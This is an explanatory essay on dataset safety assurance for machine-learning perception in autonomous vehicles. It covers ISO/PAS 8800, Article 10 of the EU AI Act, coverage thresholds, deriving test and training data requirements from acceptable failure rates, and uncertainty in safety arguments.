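ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies specifically to AI in road vehicles and explicitly covers data sets. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Qualcomm describe existing standards as high-level guidance and try to turn the data properties in ISO/PAS 8800 into measurable requirements.

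Most earlier work on driving data sets concentrates on size, types of sensor or performance on particular tasks, with little discussion of how to show that the data are adequate for safety. Surveys of these data sets often lack concrete examples of how to trace a safety goal to a measurement of the data. If the publishers of a data set report only its driving hours and sensors, users have to infer how complete and representative it is.

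For the pedestrian detector, the developers would start such a trace with an acceptable collision rate and derive from it a maximum miss rate in fog. They would then specify how many foggy frames they need for testing, and finally count the ones they have.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for a high-risk AI system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system, identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The article does not set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative".

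These duties were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and in August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), from the European research project THEMIS 5.0, discusses some new rules that start earlier, on 2 December 2026. According to the National Law Review, these are bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so they do not change when the data duties start.

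Article 10 does not apply directly to most AI in cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves these products to their own safety laws. When the EU writes new rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA describes its proposal on AI trustworthiness as a response to these requirements, so aircraft developers will encounter them mainly through aviation rules.

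### Who decides what is enough

None of these texts gives a general minimum for coverage or representativeness. In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) explains that it sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" because the guidance has to work for many kinds of system. Its users must therefore explain and justify what these words mean in their case.

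A coverage percentage depends on how wide the intervals are, so a universal minimum would mean little and would encourage developers to choose wide intervals or merge categories.

Stefani and colleagues propose thresholds for KL divergence and Cramér's V, which they describe as heuristic. A test set can score well against such a threshold and still understate the failure rate. Suppose a quarter of driving takes place at night, but only 14 percent of test frames show night scenes. KL divergence is 0.04, which counts as "excellent". If the detector fails on 10 percent of night frames and 1 percent of the others, its failure rate is 3.3 percent in use but 2.3 percent in the test. Cramér's V is 0.25, or "moderate", and gives more warning in this case.

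Developers who knew the failure rates by night and by day could work out how much mismatch is acceptable. But they could also use those rates to calculate the failure rate in use directly, so they would not need a threshold for the mismatch.

### Deriving a threshold from a required failure rate

A better justification starts with how much harm people will accept. Paterson and colleagues outline the first steps for stop signs. Developers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. They then divide that number by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance, which gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.

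The camera records each sign in many frames, so the next step is to set a requirement for single frames. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of frames where one is within 80 metres. Paterson and colleagues do not give the numbers used to derive this figure. Whether it is strict enough depends on how misses are distributed.

Suppose the car may miss one sign in 500, and its detector just meets the requirement to detect 95 percent of signs in each frame. If misses in successive frames are independent, the chance of missing a sign ten frames in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion. But if the detector misses a sign partly hidden by a branch either in every frame or in none, the car could miss 5 percent of signs completely with the same per-frame detection rate, which is 25 times the acceptable rate of missed signs.

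**Test data** are the easiest part of the derivation. Suppose the pedestrian detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000 overall, and the developers allocate a tenth of this limit, 0.00001, to foggy nights with heavy occlusion. These make up 0.2 percent of encounters, so the highest acceptable failure rate in this condition is:

f = 0.00001 / 0.002 = 0.005

By the rule of three, the developers need about 600 independent test encounters without a failure to show this at 95 percent confidence. If the condition turns out to make up 0.4 percent of encounters, they need 1,200.

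**Coverage** needs a different calculation. Suppose the developers allocate another 0.00001 to conditions for which they have no data, and assume that the detector always fails in them. The conditions that the data cover must then account for at least 99.999 percent of encounters. The original data covered 98.1 percent of cells, but this figure cannot be compared with the requirement because it does not depend on how often the two missing combinations occur in use.

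Training data are the hardest part because no general formula gives the number of examples a network needs to reach a required failure rate. Learning theory provides some bounds, but the Fraunhofer paper points out that real projects often violate their assumptions, such as that examples are independent and that the distribution doesn't change.

Developers can instead train the detector on increasing amounts of data and extrapolate. Suppose it misses 10 percent of pedestrians after training on 300 foggy frames, and the target is 0.5 percent. Developers need 6,000 frames if the failure rate is inversely proportional to the number of frames, but 120,000 if it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. A few measurements with small training sets may not distinguish these two patterns. If some frames are too ambiguous for anyone to label correctly, the detector may never reach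 0.5 percent.

Developers can sometimes relax the requirement on the detector by changing the rest of the system. If they add a radar that misses 20 percent of these pedestrians independently of the camera, the detector can miss up to 2.5 percent, because the two sensors together still miss only 0.5 percent. About 120 failure-free tests would be enough to show that the detector meets this limit. If the developers test both sensors together to avoid assuming independence, they again need 600 encounters.

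This kind of derivation is rarely possible in full because it requires an agreed level of acceptable harm, reliable exposure figures, knowledge of how failures depend on one another and a way to predict the effect of more training data. It works best for a system with few inputs, a narrow ODD and good records of use.

### Uncertainty in the argument itself

Even a carefully derived threshold depends on claims that developers cannot fully prove. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls this problem assurance uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge about whether the safety argument is complete and valid. One source is that the failure rate developers estimate from samples can differ from the rate in operation, which depends on how often each input occurs. For a task as complex as driving, nobody can know this distribution perfectly.

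The paper uses a hierarchy by the economist Sheila Dow to separate four levels of uncertainty. The table applies it to the pedestrian detector.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example for foggy nights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance events in the world | Whether a person steps out from behind a van |
| 2 | The statistical precision of a measurement | After 30 misses in 300 frames, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 14 percent |
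| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether fog staged on a test track resembles fog in traffic |
| 4 | Whether developers understand how the situation works | Whether weather, light, road type and occlusion are the parameters that matter |

Filming another 3,000 frames on the same test track would narrow the confidence interval around the measured miss rate. The safety case would still be weak without evidence that the track resembles real traffic and that the developers chose the right parameters.

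The paper then looks for weak points in an argument for a pedestrian detector. Developers can describe what counts as a pedestrian only in words, so they may overlook important characteristics. One remedy is to require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not. It would still have to detect someone carrying a mattress, but it would not need to recognise them as a person. Developers can also restrict where the car operates, or keep collecting evidence after release.

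The paper finds similar problems with monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. To show that a monitor works, developers need to define "unfamiliar" and have enough unfamiliar inputs for testing. But such inputs are rare, and the definition depends on the same incomplete description of the environment. Developers who add a monitor to the safety case therefore still need to justify the list of conditions.

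In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which represent how one factor affects another. Developers could use these models to make more rigorous claims about whether their safety requirements are complete and consistent.

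A causal model might have helped with the perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. If the model had included the effect of rain on what people wear, developers could have seen that adding artificial rain to fair-weather images was not enough. But someone would still have had to think of that link. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will always remain in complex environments, and recommend repeatedly reviewing the argument to make clear how strong its claims are.

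A precise coverage figure can make a safety argument look stronger than it is, because so much depends on judgement, and this is dangerous if developers treat a high figure as proof of safety. But even an imperfect measure can show that a claim has no support. If the safety case claims that the training data contain every required condition, and a count finds no examples of one of them, such as heavy occlusion on a foggy motorway at night, the claim is false. The assessor can then send the argument back without agreeing on a threshold or knowing how often the condition occurs.
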